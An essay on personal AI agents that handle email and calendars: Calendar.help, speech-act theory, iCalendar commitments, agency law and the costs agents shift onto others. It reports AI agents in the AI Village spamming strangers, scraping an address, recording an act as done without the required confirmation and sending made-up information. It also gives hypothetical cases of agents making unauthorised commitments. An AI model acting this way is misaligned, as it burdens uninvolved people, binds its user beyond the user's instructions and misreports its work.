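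The last and largest trial ran for almost five months in 2016 at a technology company with about 100,000 employees. The researchers sought out people who often met outsiders, such as recruiters and sales staff. The 178 users asked Cal to arrange 1,894 meetings with 1,981 different invitees, or about eleven invitees per user. Cal scheduled 1,626 of the meetings, or 86%, although the paper gives the share as 82%. The organisers cancelled the rest, many of which were test requests or came from recruiters writing to people who may not have wanted a new job.

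Only 39% of the requests were completed without an experienced worker. These took an average of 2.6 minutes of human work, compared with 19.3 minutes for the others. Most of the common reasons for calling in an experienced worker involved invitees who sent several replies, gave an answer the system didn't expect, couldn't make any of the proposed times, or didn't answer at all. These problems arose even though 84% of the requests were for meetings between just two people.

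### What Calendar.help's invitees had to do

One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting. Cranshaw and colleagues give no matching figure for invitees, who still had to compare the proposed times with their own calendars and write back. Cal wrote to each invitee separately, and only when it needed something from them, so nobody had to follow a long group discussion. But invitees to a large meeting couldn't see one another's answers. Cranshaw and colleagues suggest that a shared poll may work better in that case, because people sometimes become more flexible when they learn what suits the others.

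Users especially liked not having to chase people. The first automatic reminder brought in an estimated 15% to 22% more replies, which suggests that some invitees had forgotten or put off answering. But one job candidate complained to a recruiter that Cal was too pushy, and the recruiter had to smooth things over. The researchers then restricted reminders to business hours. Even with reminders, 14% of requests never received an answer, so the researchers planned for the system to abandon a request after the second reminder unless the organiser stepped in. That limit also protects invitees, who may be using silence to say no.

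An agent that keeps asking people for a response can produce worse results than getting no response. Grudin's 1994 article describes a work management system that repeatedly asked any employee who reported a "priority problem" for progress reports to send to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the system alerted an administrator to this, the employees wrote a program that opened the files from time to time and changed the dates. The files then passed the system's checks, but the information in them had become useless.

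Many invitees thought Cal was a person. Some users called it a bot or a virtual assistant when they introduced it, while others just called it their assistant. Since human assistants usually work for senior people, some users felt that Cal raised their status. One was uncomfortable with this because his job was to build relationships with peers at other companies, so he sometimes called Cal his colleague.

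Users typically avoided Cal when they wanted to meet someone more senior in their own organisation. They seem to have sensed that asking someone to deal with an assistant could look presumptuous. The extra work may therefore have fallen mostly on peers, juniors and outsiders, who had less power to object. The paper relies on users' accounts, so its evidence of how invitees felt comes mainly from the complaints and compliments that users passed on.

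### Booking links

With a booking link, the invitee chooses the time. Ana would set the hours when she is willing to meet and send Farah a link to them. Farah would compare them with her own calendar and pick a time. This is much the same work as answering Cal, except that Farah can settle the time immediately and nobody has to interpret her reply. If none of the hours suits her, she still has to write to Ana or reschedule something of her own.

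In January 2022 the investor Sam Lessin started a long argument on Twitter by describing it as a "Get in line" move to send someone a link from Calendly, a scheduling service that by then had more than 10 million users. As McElroy (2022) reports in *How ‘book a time on my calendar’ became one of the most…*, Lessin believed that sending a link signals to recipients that they matter less than the sender. He thought the two sides should discuss their priorities and both adjust. Many people replied that they had never imagined anyone could take offence. Calendly's marketing chief said senders could easily solve the problem by adding a sentence inviting the other person to propose times or send their own link.

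Cait Lamberton, a marketing professor who has studied dignity at work, told McElroy that people feel respected when others listen to them and they have some control. She thought an email account that automatically answers with a booking link, without any personal exchange, could seem very disrespectful. A personal agent might do something similar. Calendly's suggested wording could help, but only if the agent can handle a reply that proposes something else.

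There is little good research on how recipients feel about these links. *Making scheduling human* (Thompson, 2021), a Calendly guide, cites an informal poll in which 32% of respondents found automated scheduling tools impersonal or a bit rude. Another Calendly page, *Public opinion on scheduling etiquette is shifting*, describes an informal 2020 poll that split evenly. Two informal polls with different questions can't establish a trend, though Calendly presents the even split as a sign that people are getting used to links. PRSA's *What to Consider When Scheduling a Meeting* quotes a Wall Street Journal article whose point is closer to Grudin's. According to the article, scheduling apps usually make more work for the invitee than for the inviter, even if they reduce the total number of messages.

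### Measuring the invitee's effort

*Togedule* (Song, Ashktorab and Malone, 2025) measured the effort of answering scheduling requests directly. In the study, 48 people were given made-up schedules and asked to indicate when they could attend a meeting, using written messages, a shared calendar or a tool called Togedule. The tool first shows all the possible times. As answers come in, it uses a language model to decide how far to narrow the choice to times that suit most people. Participants reported significantly less mental load with Togedule than with either alternative, though some other measures of workload were worse.

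This helps later respondents most, because they have fewer times to check. But they also have less influence, since the tool steers them towards times that already suit other people. Song and colleagues therefore added a button that lets them see more options. If an agent asked Ben first and Dana last, Ben would do more of the work and have more say over which times stayed under consideration, even if the agent's messages to both were equally polite.

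In an earlier trial with ten people, six of whom played attendees, Song and colleagues also found that people don't report all the times they could manage. One attendee faced so many slots that they marked only the ones that looked popular. Another left out times they could manage to emphasise the ones that suited them best. If Ana's agent treats every unmarked hour as a refusal, it may ask someone to move an appointment even though everyone could have met at an unmarked hour.

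## How an agent's action commits someone

Accepting an invitation for Thursday at 4 is a promise that other people will plan around, while marking that time as possible in a poll only gives them information. A personal agent can do either in its user's name, and one word in an email may determine which it has done.

### Requests, promises and counteroffers

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances are actions. Saying "I pronounce you husband and wife", for example, can marry two people. John Searle later sorted these speech acts into five kinds, of which directives and commissives matter most for arranging work. A speaker uses a directive to try to get someone else to do something, and a commissive to commit to doing something themselves. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, calls these requests and promises, and they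 are the basis of an account of office work he developed with Fernando Flores.

Promises and instructions don't need special wording. "I guess" can be a promise, and "It's time for lunch" can be an observation or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom. But both sides have to know that the act took place. An apology that nobody hears isn't an apology, and by the same reasoning, an acceptance left unsent in an agent's drafts doesn't commit anyone.

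Requests and promises are part of longer exchanges, which Winograd calls conversations for action. After one person asks another for something, only a few moves make sense at each point. Suppose Ana asks Ben for an hour on Tuesday at 10 to agree a price, but he would rather keep the morning for writing.

| State | How Ana and Ben got there | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Request open | Ana asks for Tuesday at 10. | Ben can promise, decline or make a counteroffer. Ana can withdraw the request. |
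| Counteroffer open | Ben offers Tuesday at 2 instead. | Ana can accept, make another counteroffer or drop the request. |
| Promise made | Ana accepts 2 o'clock. | Ben can keep the promise and report that he has. Either of them can propose a change or back out. |
| Completion reported | They meet on Tuesday. | Ana can declare herself satisfied, or object that they still have no price, which reopens the promise. |
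| Closed | Ana is satisfied, or raises no objection. | Neither is waiting for the other. |

A refusal or a cancellation also closes the conversation, but without a meeting.

While Ana's request is open, nobody has promised anything, though Ben probably owes her an answer. But if Ben counters with 2 o'clock, Ana can turn that into a promise by accepting, and Ben has no further say. If Ben's agent makes counteroffers for him, a one-word reply from Ana can commit him to a time he has never considered.

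In this scheme only one person makes a promise, but a meeting takes at least two people. When Ana requests a meeting, she also offers her own time, so Ben can fairly complain if he gives up the hour and she doesn't come.

Winograd also counts silence as a move. If Ana says nothing for a while after the meeting, Ben can assume she is satisfied. In Winograd's example of a hospital ward, staff assume a colleague has accepted a request unless the colleague rejects it. That works among people who share the convention, so Ana's agent would be wrong to apply it to Farah, the supplier at another company.

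### The Coordinator and the argument about it

Winograd describes The Coordinator, a commercial office program built on this scheme. Before writing a message, the sender chose what kind it was, such as a request or an offer. For a request, the program prompted the sender for deadlines for the reply and for the job itself. The recipient then got a menu of replies that included promising, declining and making a counteroffer. Another option, "commit-to-commit", covered answers such as "I'll let you know by Thursday if I can do it." The program could therefore list conversations in which someone was waiting for the user separately from those in which the user had promised something.

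The Coordinator did not interpret the text. A sender could label the single word "Noon?" a request, and a recipient who often had lunch with them would know what it meant. With a personal agent, a language model does the labelling. If Ben writes "Tuesday might work", Ana's agent has to treat this as a promise, a counteroffer or neither, and Ben may never learn which it chose.

Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that building such categories into office software brings "an agenda of discipline and control". She drew on studies of recorded conversation, which show that a speaker's meaning develops during the exchange, partly through the listener's responses. With a menu, people have to declare their meaning in advance and in someone else's vocabulary. The menu also creates a record that colleagues can use to hold one another to account. The Coordinator's designers had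 reported that it worked best where people were confident of their position and power, and Suchman concluded that it reproduced the existing order. Workplace reports suggested that people used the parts they liked and ignored the rest.

Winograd (1994) replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* by comparing the program to bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying for supplies out of it. This worked until the business grew. A company with 10,000 employees needs standard accounts, and Winograd thought that people who rarely meet also need a standard way to track requests and promises. He had never claimed that the scheme captured everything in a conversation.

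He conceded several of Suchman's points. Explicit categories had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that the people who do the work should help design the categories, and that it is dangerous to believe any such record captures what a situation means to the people in it.

In her rejoinder, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) said she was concerned about who defines categories and whose interests they serve, not about categories as such. She thought The Coordinator presented managers' concerns as if they were everyone's.

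Winograd was right that people who hardly know each other need some shared moves, and calendar programs now routinely supply them. But Suchman's concern is more serious when an agent does the labelling. People who used The Coordinator at least chose the labels for their own messages. If Ben writes "Tuesday might work" and Ana's agent records it as an acceptance, Ana's software has determined what Ben promised.

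### The same moves in a calendar invitation

Calendar programs made by different companies can exchange invitations because they follow common standards, known as iCalendar. Daboo (2009), in *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)*, sets out the messages that pass between the organiser of a meeting and its attendees:

- **REQUEST** invites people to a meeting. The organiser also uses it to change the time or details of a meeting that is already in their calendars.
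- **REPLY** returns an attendee's answer.
- **COUNTER** proposes a change, such as another time. The organiser can refuse with DECLINECOUNTER, or can agree by rescheduling the meeting and sending everyone affected a new REQUEST.
- **CANCEL** calls the meeting off or removes someone from it.

The calendar entry also records each attendee's status. *Participation Status*, another part of the iCalendar standards, lists the possible values for a meeting. The status is "needs action" until the attendee answers, then changes to accepted, declined or tentative, or to delegated if the attendee is sending someone else. An acceptance corresponds to Winograd's promise and a COUNTER to his counteroffer. "Tentative" is close to "I'll let you know", but it sets no date for a final answer.

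The standard favours the organiser more than Winograd's scheme does. Daboo writes that the organiser has "complete control" over the master copy of the event, and attendees can only suggest changes. The standard also has no step for reporting that a meeting achieved its purpose, so a calendar can show that Ana and Ben met but not that they still have no price.

The standard has a field, SENT-BY, for some of the information that people affected by an agent may want. It shows that someone acted on behalf of the organiser or an attendee, for example because the organiser was ill. It was meant for one calendar user standing in for another, and senders may leave it out.

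Agents may also have fewer ways to reply to an invitation than the standard provides. Nylas sells software that gives AI agents their own mailboxes and calendars. According to Nylas' *How Agent Account calendars work*, an agent can answer an invitation with yes, no or maybe, but it cannot make a counterproposal directly. It has to answer no or maybe, suggest another time by email and leave the organiser to create a new event. The organiser may therefore have to do by hand what a COUNTER message would have done.

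### Proposals, holds, acceptances and moves

Two entries for the same hour can look alike in a calendar but commit different people.

| What the agent has done | Whom it commits |
|---|---|
| **Proposal:** it asks Dana whether Thursday at 4 would suit her. | Nobody yet, though Dana may expect Ana to be willing to meet then if she says yes. |
| **Hold:** it blocks Thursday at 4 in Ana's calendar and tells Dana so. | Ana, to a small degree. Dana can expect the hour to stay free while she decides. |
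| **Accepted invitation:** it invites Dana, and she accepts. | Dana and Ana, who can each expect the other to come. |
| **Meeting moved without a new acceptance:** it moves Ana's one-to-one with Eli from Friday at 9 to Friday at 11. | Ana, who has offered the new time. Eli agreed to 9 but not to 11. |

A calendar hold can commit the invitee but not the organiser, because iCalendar lets an organiser mark a whole meeting as tentative, separately from the attendees' answers. If Ana's agent sends Dana a tentative meeting and Dana accepts, Dana has promised to attend a meeting that Ana hasn't yet committed to. Dana may then keep the hour free for days after Ana has settled on another time. An expiry date on the hold would help, like the answer-by date in The Coordinator.

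*Attendee Participation Status*, a standard for calendar servers, requires the server to reset every attendee's status to "needs action", except the organiser's, when the start, end or length of a meeting changes. Eli's acceptance of a 9 o'clock meeting therefore doesn't carry over if the meeting moves to 11. A change of location doesn't automatically reset anyone's status, although a server may let the organiser ask everyone to reply again.

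In practice Eli may find it hard to stay uncommitted. When a Nylas agent reschedules an event, the event moves in every participant's calendar. Colleagues looking for a free hour may see Eli as busy at 11, and Ana may take his silence for agreement. If Eli accepted the one-to-one only at its earlier time, her agent would be wrong to report it as "confirmed for 11".

Some changes reach only one side. Nylas lets a developer delete an event without notifying anyone, and the meeting then stays in the other people's calendars, so Eli could turn up to a meeting that is no longer in Ana's calendar. If the agent has used up its daily allowance of emails, a new event still goes into its own calendar but no invitations go out, so Ana would be waiting for people who knew nothing about the meeting. Neither change commits the other side to anything new, because they were never told about it.

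### Authority to bind the user

Accepting an invitation rarely creates a contract, so the law matters more when an agent hires someone, buys something or agrees to deliver work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the American rules on people who act for others. Courts often rely on it, although it isn't a statute.

An agent has **actual authority** to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it done. Instructions are never complete, so actual authority includes implied authority to do what the task reasonably requires. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a person told to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one if the $95 courier seems more reliable. An agent who spends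 $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

**Apparent authority** depends on what the other side reasonably believes. That belief must come from something the principal did, so an agent can't create this authority just by claiming to have it. Riedl and Desai mention a job title, a business card and an email signature as things another party may rely on. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If Ana dismisses an assistant without telling her suppliers, the assistant's next order may still bind her.

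If an agent had neither kind of authority, the other side can usually hold the agent liable. Someone who makes a deal for another person implicitly guarantees that they have the power to do so, which lawyers call the **warranty of authority**. Riedl and Desai explain that a third party can sue the agent for losses caused by exceeding that power, and so doesn't have to check the agent's authority beforehand. Singapore Law Watch says business would become much slower and more expensive if people had to make enquiries before every deal, which is a practical reason for looking beyond actual authority.

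### When the agent is software

These rules assume that the agent is a person. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship to which both the principal and the agent agree, and a textbook by Kleinberger (2011) states that a computer program cannot be an agent, even if it acts as an intermediary. A program has no money and can't be sued, so its warranty of authority would be worthless and the user couldn't recover the extra $50 from it. The loss has to fall on the user, the other side or perhaps the company that supplied the agent.

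American law on electronic contracts largely treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the user can't always disown what the program agrees to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one. The act covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed, explicitly or through their conduct, to deal electronically, so it doesn't turn a casual lunch invitation into a contract.

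Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract also isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Attribution is rarely difficult with a simple ordering program, but it is less clear how courts will treat a language model that ignores a plain instruction from its user. The 1999 act lets a person escape some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake. That rule would help Farah if she typed the wrong quantity to Ana's agent, but it wouldn't help Ana if her agent made the mistake.

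In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, after the chatbot had offered a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the decision in *Law at the Speed of AI* when discussing who answers for an automated agent's conduct. They also point out that today's technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not under what legal authority it acted. For example, Ana's agent may be able to send any email from her account, but this doesn't show what she wanted it to promise.

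Riedl and Desai expect courts to borrow from agency law when they decide whether an AI agent's action commits someone, although they warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent. They are not very worried about mistaken purchases, because a seller normally checks a card or account before completing a sale, and a bank can often reverse the payment. Email and calendars lack these safeguards, so no similar check would stop an agent from promising that its user will finish a report by Thursday. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an agent can make promises before any payment check takes place.

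### Three promises Ana did not make herself

Suppose Ana has told her agent to accept her team's invitations whenever she is free. Her teammate Chen invites her to an hour-long budget review on Monday at 3, when she is free, and the agent accepts. Because the agent followed her instruction, Ana has promised Chen that she will attend, even if she first hears about the meeting on Monday morning.

If Ana asked only for a summary of her invitations, the agent had no permission to answer them, but Chen's calendar shows that she accepted. He probably has no legal claim, but the reasoning behind apparent authority still applies, because Ana connected the agent to her account and Chen couldn't see the limits on its permission. She can back out, since under Daboo's standard a later reply replaces an earlier one. But if Chen has already rescheduled two other people to fit her in, changing her reply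 is not enough to meet her obligation to him.

Suppose Ana's agent tells a client that Ben will send the figures by Thursday, and nobody has asked Ben. A promise commits the person who makes it, so the client can reasonably expect Ana to see that the figures arrive. If she has authority to speak for her company, the promise may commit the company as well. It doesn't commit Ben, because he did nothing to make the client believe he had agreed. That may change if Ana is his manager and can assign him the work, because the promise then amounts to an instruction that reaches him through the client. Even if she isn't, Ben will have to do the work or disappoint someone who is counting on him.

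Ben could have more to lose if he were a freelancer and the agent had sold two days of his time. Under the American Law Institute's rule on estoppel, a person who gave no authority may still be liable to someone who relied on the deal, if that person knew of the mistaken belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A freelancer copied into the agent's email would therefore be unwise to ignore it. The agent could have avoided this problem by asking Ben first and telling the client, "I'll confirm by noon whether we can do Thursday." That message would commit Ana to giving an answer without committing Ben to the work. Ben's agreement would then be meaningful, provided he was free to refuse.

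In the last case, Ana asks her agent to hire a photographer for her mother's birthday. She allows up to $1,000 and forbids any non-refundable deposit. The agent writes from her email address and agrees to pay $900, with half due now and non-refundable. The photographer turns down another client for that day before Ana sees the terms.

A human assistant who did this would have had no actual authority, because Ana had forbidden it. The assistant would probably have had apparent authority, since Ana had handed over the task and the email account, and the photographer didn't know about her instruction. The deal would then bind Ana, but she could try to recover the deposit from the assistant.

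With an AI agent, the photographer's case against Ana is probably at least as strong. The message came from her address and looked as if she had written it, and under the electronic contracting rules it doesn't matter that she hadn't read the terms. But she has no assistant to recover the money from, and any claim against the agent's maker would depend on the maker's terms of service and product liability law. The outcome could be different if the email had said that it came from Ana's AI agent and that the agent could not agree to a deposit without her approval. The photographer could not then reasonably have relied on the agent's yes when turning the other client away.

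## Costs to other people and how much weight they get

The photographer turned away a client because of one email from Ana's agent. Most of the costs that agents pass on are much smaller, too small to consult a lawyer about. Someone has to read a message, decide whether it needs an answer, and reply if it does. Someone has to check the agent's draft or report and correct any mistakes. If the agent moves a meeting, someone may have to rearrange the rest of their day. The cost to a person of moving something already in their calendar is called the displacement cost, and it can be far greater than the minute spent reading the update.

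Colleagues imposed on one another before they had agents. Dabbish and Kraut's *Awareness Displays and Interruption in Teams* starts from the observation that most interruptions at work benefit the person who interrupts at the other person's expense. In their experiment, people were motivated to time their interruptions using a display that showed how busy a remote partner was, even when the two were not rewarded as a team. So people may be considerate without being rewarded for it, but whether an agent is considerate depends on its design and instructions.

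### Twenty minutes for Ana, thirty-six for her colleagues

Suppose Ana needs to know who repaired the meeting-room projector two years ago. She could find out from old invoices in about 20 minutes. Her agent emails 12 colleagues instead, and one of them remembers. Each of the 12 spends three minutes on the email: half a minute reading it, a minute trying to remember, half a minute replying and a minute getting back to work. Ana saves about 20 minutes and her colleagues spend 36, so the group loses about 16 minutes.

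Whether the agent should have sent the emails depends on how much weight it gives to other people's time. A simple rule is to act only if

**B > w × C**

where B is the user's net benefit, C is the total cost to everyone else, and w is how much a minute of someone else's time counts compared with a minute of the user's. If w is 0, other people's time doesn't count at all. If w is 1, it counts as much as Ana's.

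Here the agent should act only if 20 > 36w, so w, the weight on the colleagues' time, must be below 20/36, or about 0.56. At a weight of 0.5, their 36 minutes count as 18 and the request narrowly passes, but at 0.6 they count as 21.6 and it fails.

A request that passes may still not be the best one. Suppose the agent asks only the three people most likely to remember. Sometimes none of them will, so this saves Ana 15 minutes on average, and it takes nine minutes of the others' time. This request passes even if w is 1. Asking all 12 is better only if 20 − 36w is greater than 15 − 9w, which requires w to be below about 0.19. If w is 0.5, an agent that tested only the request to all 12 would send it, even though asking three is better by its own weighting.

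Minutes are a crude measure, because a three-minute interruption disrupts Ben more in the middle of his writing block than on a train. Converting minutes to money by salary would create another problem, because the agent would send its questions to the most junior people first.

### When asking costs almost nothing

Emailing her 12 colleagues herself, at two minutes an email, would have taken Ana 24 minutes to save 20, so she would have asked only one or two people or looked through the invoices instead. The effort of writing would have limited how many colleagues she interrupted, and an agent removes most of that effort.

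*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) models this problem for email between strangers. Each message has a value to the sender and a value to the recipient, and each bears a cost, one for sending and one for reading. The message benefits the two together if the total value exceeds the total cost. But the sender sends it whenever its value to the sender exceeds the cost of sending, which gives the recipient's value and cost no weight (w = 0). As the cost of sending falls, more messages go out that are worth very little to the sender and have negative value for the recipient.

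The effect grows when everyone has an agent. Suppose Ana and her 12 colleagues each have one, and each agent sends the other 12 people one question a week like the one about the projector. Each person saves 20 minutes a week but spends 36 answering other people's questions, a net loss of 16 minutes. This happens even though each request was worth sending for the user whose agent sent it.

When messages are easy to write, people also receive more duplicates. For more than fifty years the computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books. In November 2026 he stopped reading new reports until he could publish updated lists of the known errors. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) explains that large language models have made his readers so productive that reports arrive faster than he can read them. When he sampled recent reports at random, the vast majority repeated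 errors that someone else had already reported. These repeats take up his time without helping him, and senders can't tell whether an error has already been reported.

### What the workslop survey measured

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received and that each incident took up 1 hour and 56 minutes of their time.

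BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people, assuming about 4,000 of them are affected. Another BetterUp page gives the $186 as a cost per employee, but that would come to more than $22 million a year for the same organisation.

Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told AB magazine that the nearly two hours was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. People had to deal with colleagues' bad work before AI too. If the monthly cost shrinks in the same proportion, the part due to AI is about $32 rather than $186.

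The respondents estimated the time from memory, and they often had to guess whether AI had produced the work. BetterUp also sells coaching to employers, who are more likely to buy it if they think they have a problem. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people receive AI-generated work they have to repair, but weak evidence of how long the repairs take. It also covers work that people sent to each other, so it doesn't show whether an agent that sends messages without its user reading them would do better or worse.

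Managers send workslop to their staff, but according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, 40% of it came from coworkers and 18% went from staff to their managers.

### Security reports at curl

Better evidence comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Anyone can report a security flaw in it to the small team that maintains it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, regularly publishes how many reports the team receives and how many are correct. His figures for the time spent handling them are estimates.

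In 2025 the main problem for curl was false reports. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's submissions up to July were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all submissions described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single report could use up their time for the week.

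The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. False reports had almost disappeared by the spring, probably in large part because AI tools had improved, but the workload increased. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that by April the share of reports that identified genuine vulnerabilities had risen to 15% or 16%, and submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In May Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He spent almost all his working time on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

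Accurate reports can take longer to handle than false ones, because someone has to understand the problem, decide whether it threatens users, write a fix and publish a warning. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) put this at hours to days per issue. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that he can't refuse reports just because AI helped write them, since ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave curl's users exposed. He still objects that the reports are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. A reporter could spare him some reading by opening with a short explanation in their own words.

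The slides also quote Contrast Security's estimate of how unequal the costs can be. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. The 30 minutes is an assumption, so the estimate is more an illustration of the imbalance than a measurement.

The maintainers have tried several ways to limit the work:

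- They accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, had announced. Afterwards Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.
- In October they moved reports of minor vulnerabilities to a public page where anyone can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time.
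- They also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents produce.

Later that month one of the maintainers signed curl up for a service in which Anthropic scans free software for security flaws. The first email listed 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and found that another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one gave advice that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scan improved curl, but Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

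This complicates the weighting rule. Any good that a message does for its recipients should be subtracted from C, and some reports do enough good to make C negative. But much of the benefit of reports to curl goes to its users, while the maintainers do the work. An agent that added up everyone's gains and losses could conclude that it should keep sending reports until the maintainers were exhausted.

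### Thank-you notes from the AI Village

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals in public. The non-profit organisation Sage runs it and publishes its results as AI Digest. Just before Christmas 2025, the organisers told ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act counted only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

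According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), AI agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators. Two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. An AI model wrote the page's day-by-day account, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes, so its running totals are not very reliable.

One of the emails is much better documented. The programmer Simon Willison downloaded the project's logs to find out how Claude Opus 4.5 had come to write to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, found that the agent got Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals the author's email address. It wrote six paragraphs of thanks, checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and recorded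 the act as complete. Pike was furious about the email, but the agent had not waited for him to confirm that he appreciated it.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so probably far fewer than 300 people received one.

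Adam Binksmith, who helped create the AI Village, thought the Christmas emails had wasted very little time. He is probably right about the time. If 300 people had each spent one minute on them, the total would have been five hours. But lost time was not the main complaint. Willison argues that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time, and this objection would apply even if every email had been accurate.

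The error was in the agent's estimate of C, so a higher w would not necessarily have stopped these emails. An agent that gave Pike's interests the same weight as its user's would still have written to him if it predicted that he would be pleased. The organisers responded by telling the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, a rule that doesn't depend on guessing how a stranger will feel.

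Agents sometimes write to strangers for less friendly reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier received two emails from agents in one month. One came from an agent that had 24 hours to raise the balance of a digital wallet from $4.75 to $10 (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a very small benefit can be enough to justify an email that costs almost nothing to send.

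### Postage and attention bonds

One response is to charge the sender for the time each email takes its recipient. Even an agent that cared only about Ana would then behave as if w were 1. It wouldn't ask 12 people to save her 20 minutes, because the charge would be equivalent to 36 minutes of her time. Asking three people would still be worthwhile, because it would save her 15 minutes and the charge would be equivalent to nine.

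*Markets for Attention*, by Sunder, Cronin, Robert Kraut and colleagues, reports two laboratory experiments on postage for email and was presented at a CSCW conference in 2002. According to the Yale Daily News, groups of people earned money for solving an electronic crossword quickly and correctly, and could email one another for help. Some paid a flat rate for email, while others paid a small amount per message.

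Participants who paid per message sent fewer messages to fewer people and read a larger share of the messages they received, but they also earned less. Postage may have discouraged useful questions as well as useless ones, and Kraut warned that too high a price could hinder communication. Recipients also didn't treat postage as a sign that a message mattered, though the researchers had hoped they would.

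A student on Yale's sailing team raised another problem. He would have to pay 50 times to send one message to a list of 50 teammates, even if they all wanted it. Loder and colleagues' alternative, the attention bond, is better suited to this because it applies only to the first contact between strangers. It works as follows:

1. The recipient decides how much money a stranger must put at risk to reach them.
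2. The stranger posts that amount as a bond, and the email arrives.
3. After reading it, the recipient either keeps the money or lets the sender have it back.

Suppose a message is worth $10 to its sender and nothing to its recipient, who loses $3 worth of attention by reading it. A perfect spam filter would block the message, and the two would miss out on a combined gain of $7. If the sender instead had to post a $4 bond that the recipient could keep, the sender would still send the message, even expecting to lose the bond, and would come out $6 ahead. The recipient would come out $1 ahead. But someone sending a million advertisements worth a cent each would not risk $4 on any of them.

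Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may misstate what they want in order to get more money from senders. The blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice argued that such a system would cost billions of dollars to build and would be a constant source of fraud. Stenberg considered a similar idea for curl, charging reporters a fee and refunding it if their report was sound. He thought it would reduce the number of reports but seemed hostile for an open project, and he didn't want to manage the money. If people do want a market, a simple one may be enough. Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson (2008) found in experiments that a fixed price could produce better results overall than variable prices and screening.

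Prices also favour the rich. A well-paid executive would hardly notice a $4 bond, but it might stop an intern from writing to the one person who could help. If agents paid from their users' accounts, wealthier users could buy more of other people's attention, even for trivial requests. It helps that the intern gets the money back if the message is welcome, and that the executive at least pays the people whose time the agent uses, but the intern still has to risk losing the money.

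Giving everyone the same allowance avoids this. At curl, the limit is two open pull requests, and nobody can buy more. A company could similarly limit how many colleagues each employee's agent may contact in a week without the employee's involvement. But a question about a projector would count the same as one about a safety fault, so the limit would need an exception for urgent messages.

### Should an agent be loyal only to its user?

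A selfish agent will consider other people if it has to pay for the trouble it causes them, but most email and calendar systems don't charge for this. Without a charge, any weight the agent gives to other people has to come from its design or its user's instructions.

One position is that the agent should serve only its user, as long as it obeys the law. In the weighting rule, w would be 0 for any lawful request. This position comes close to how the law treats human agents. Riedl and Desai explain that the duty of loyalty requires everything an agent does within the relationship to be for the principal's benefit, although a principal can never authorise breaking the law.

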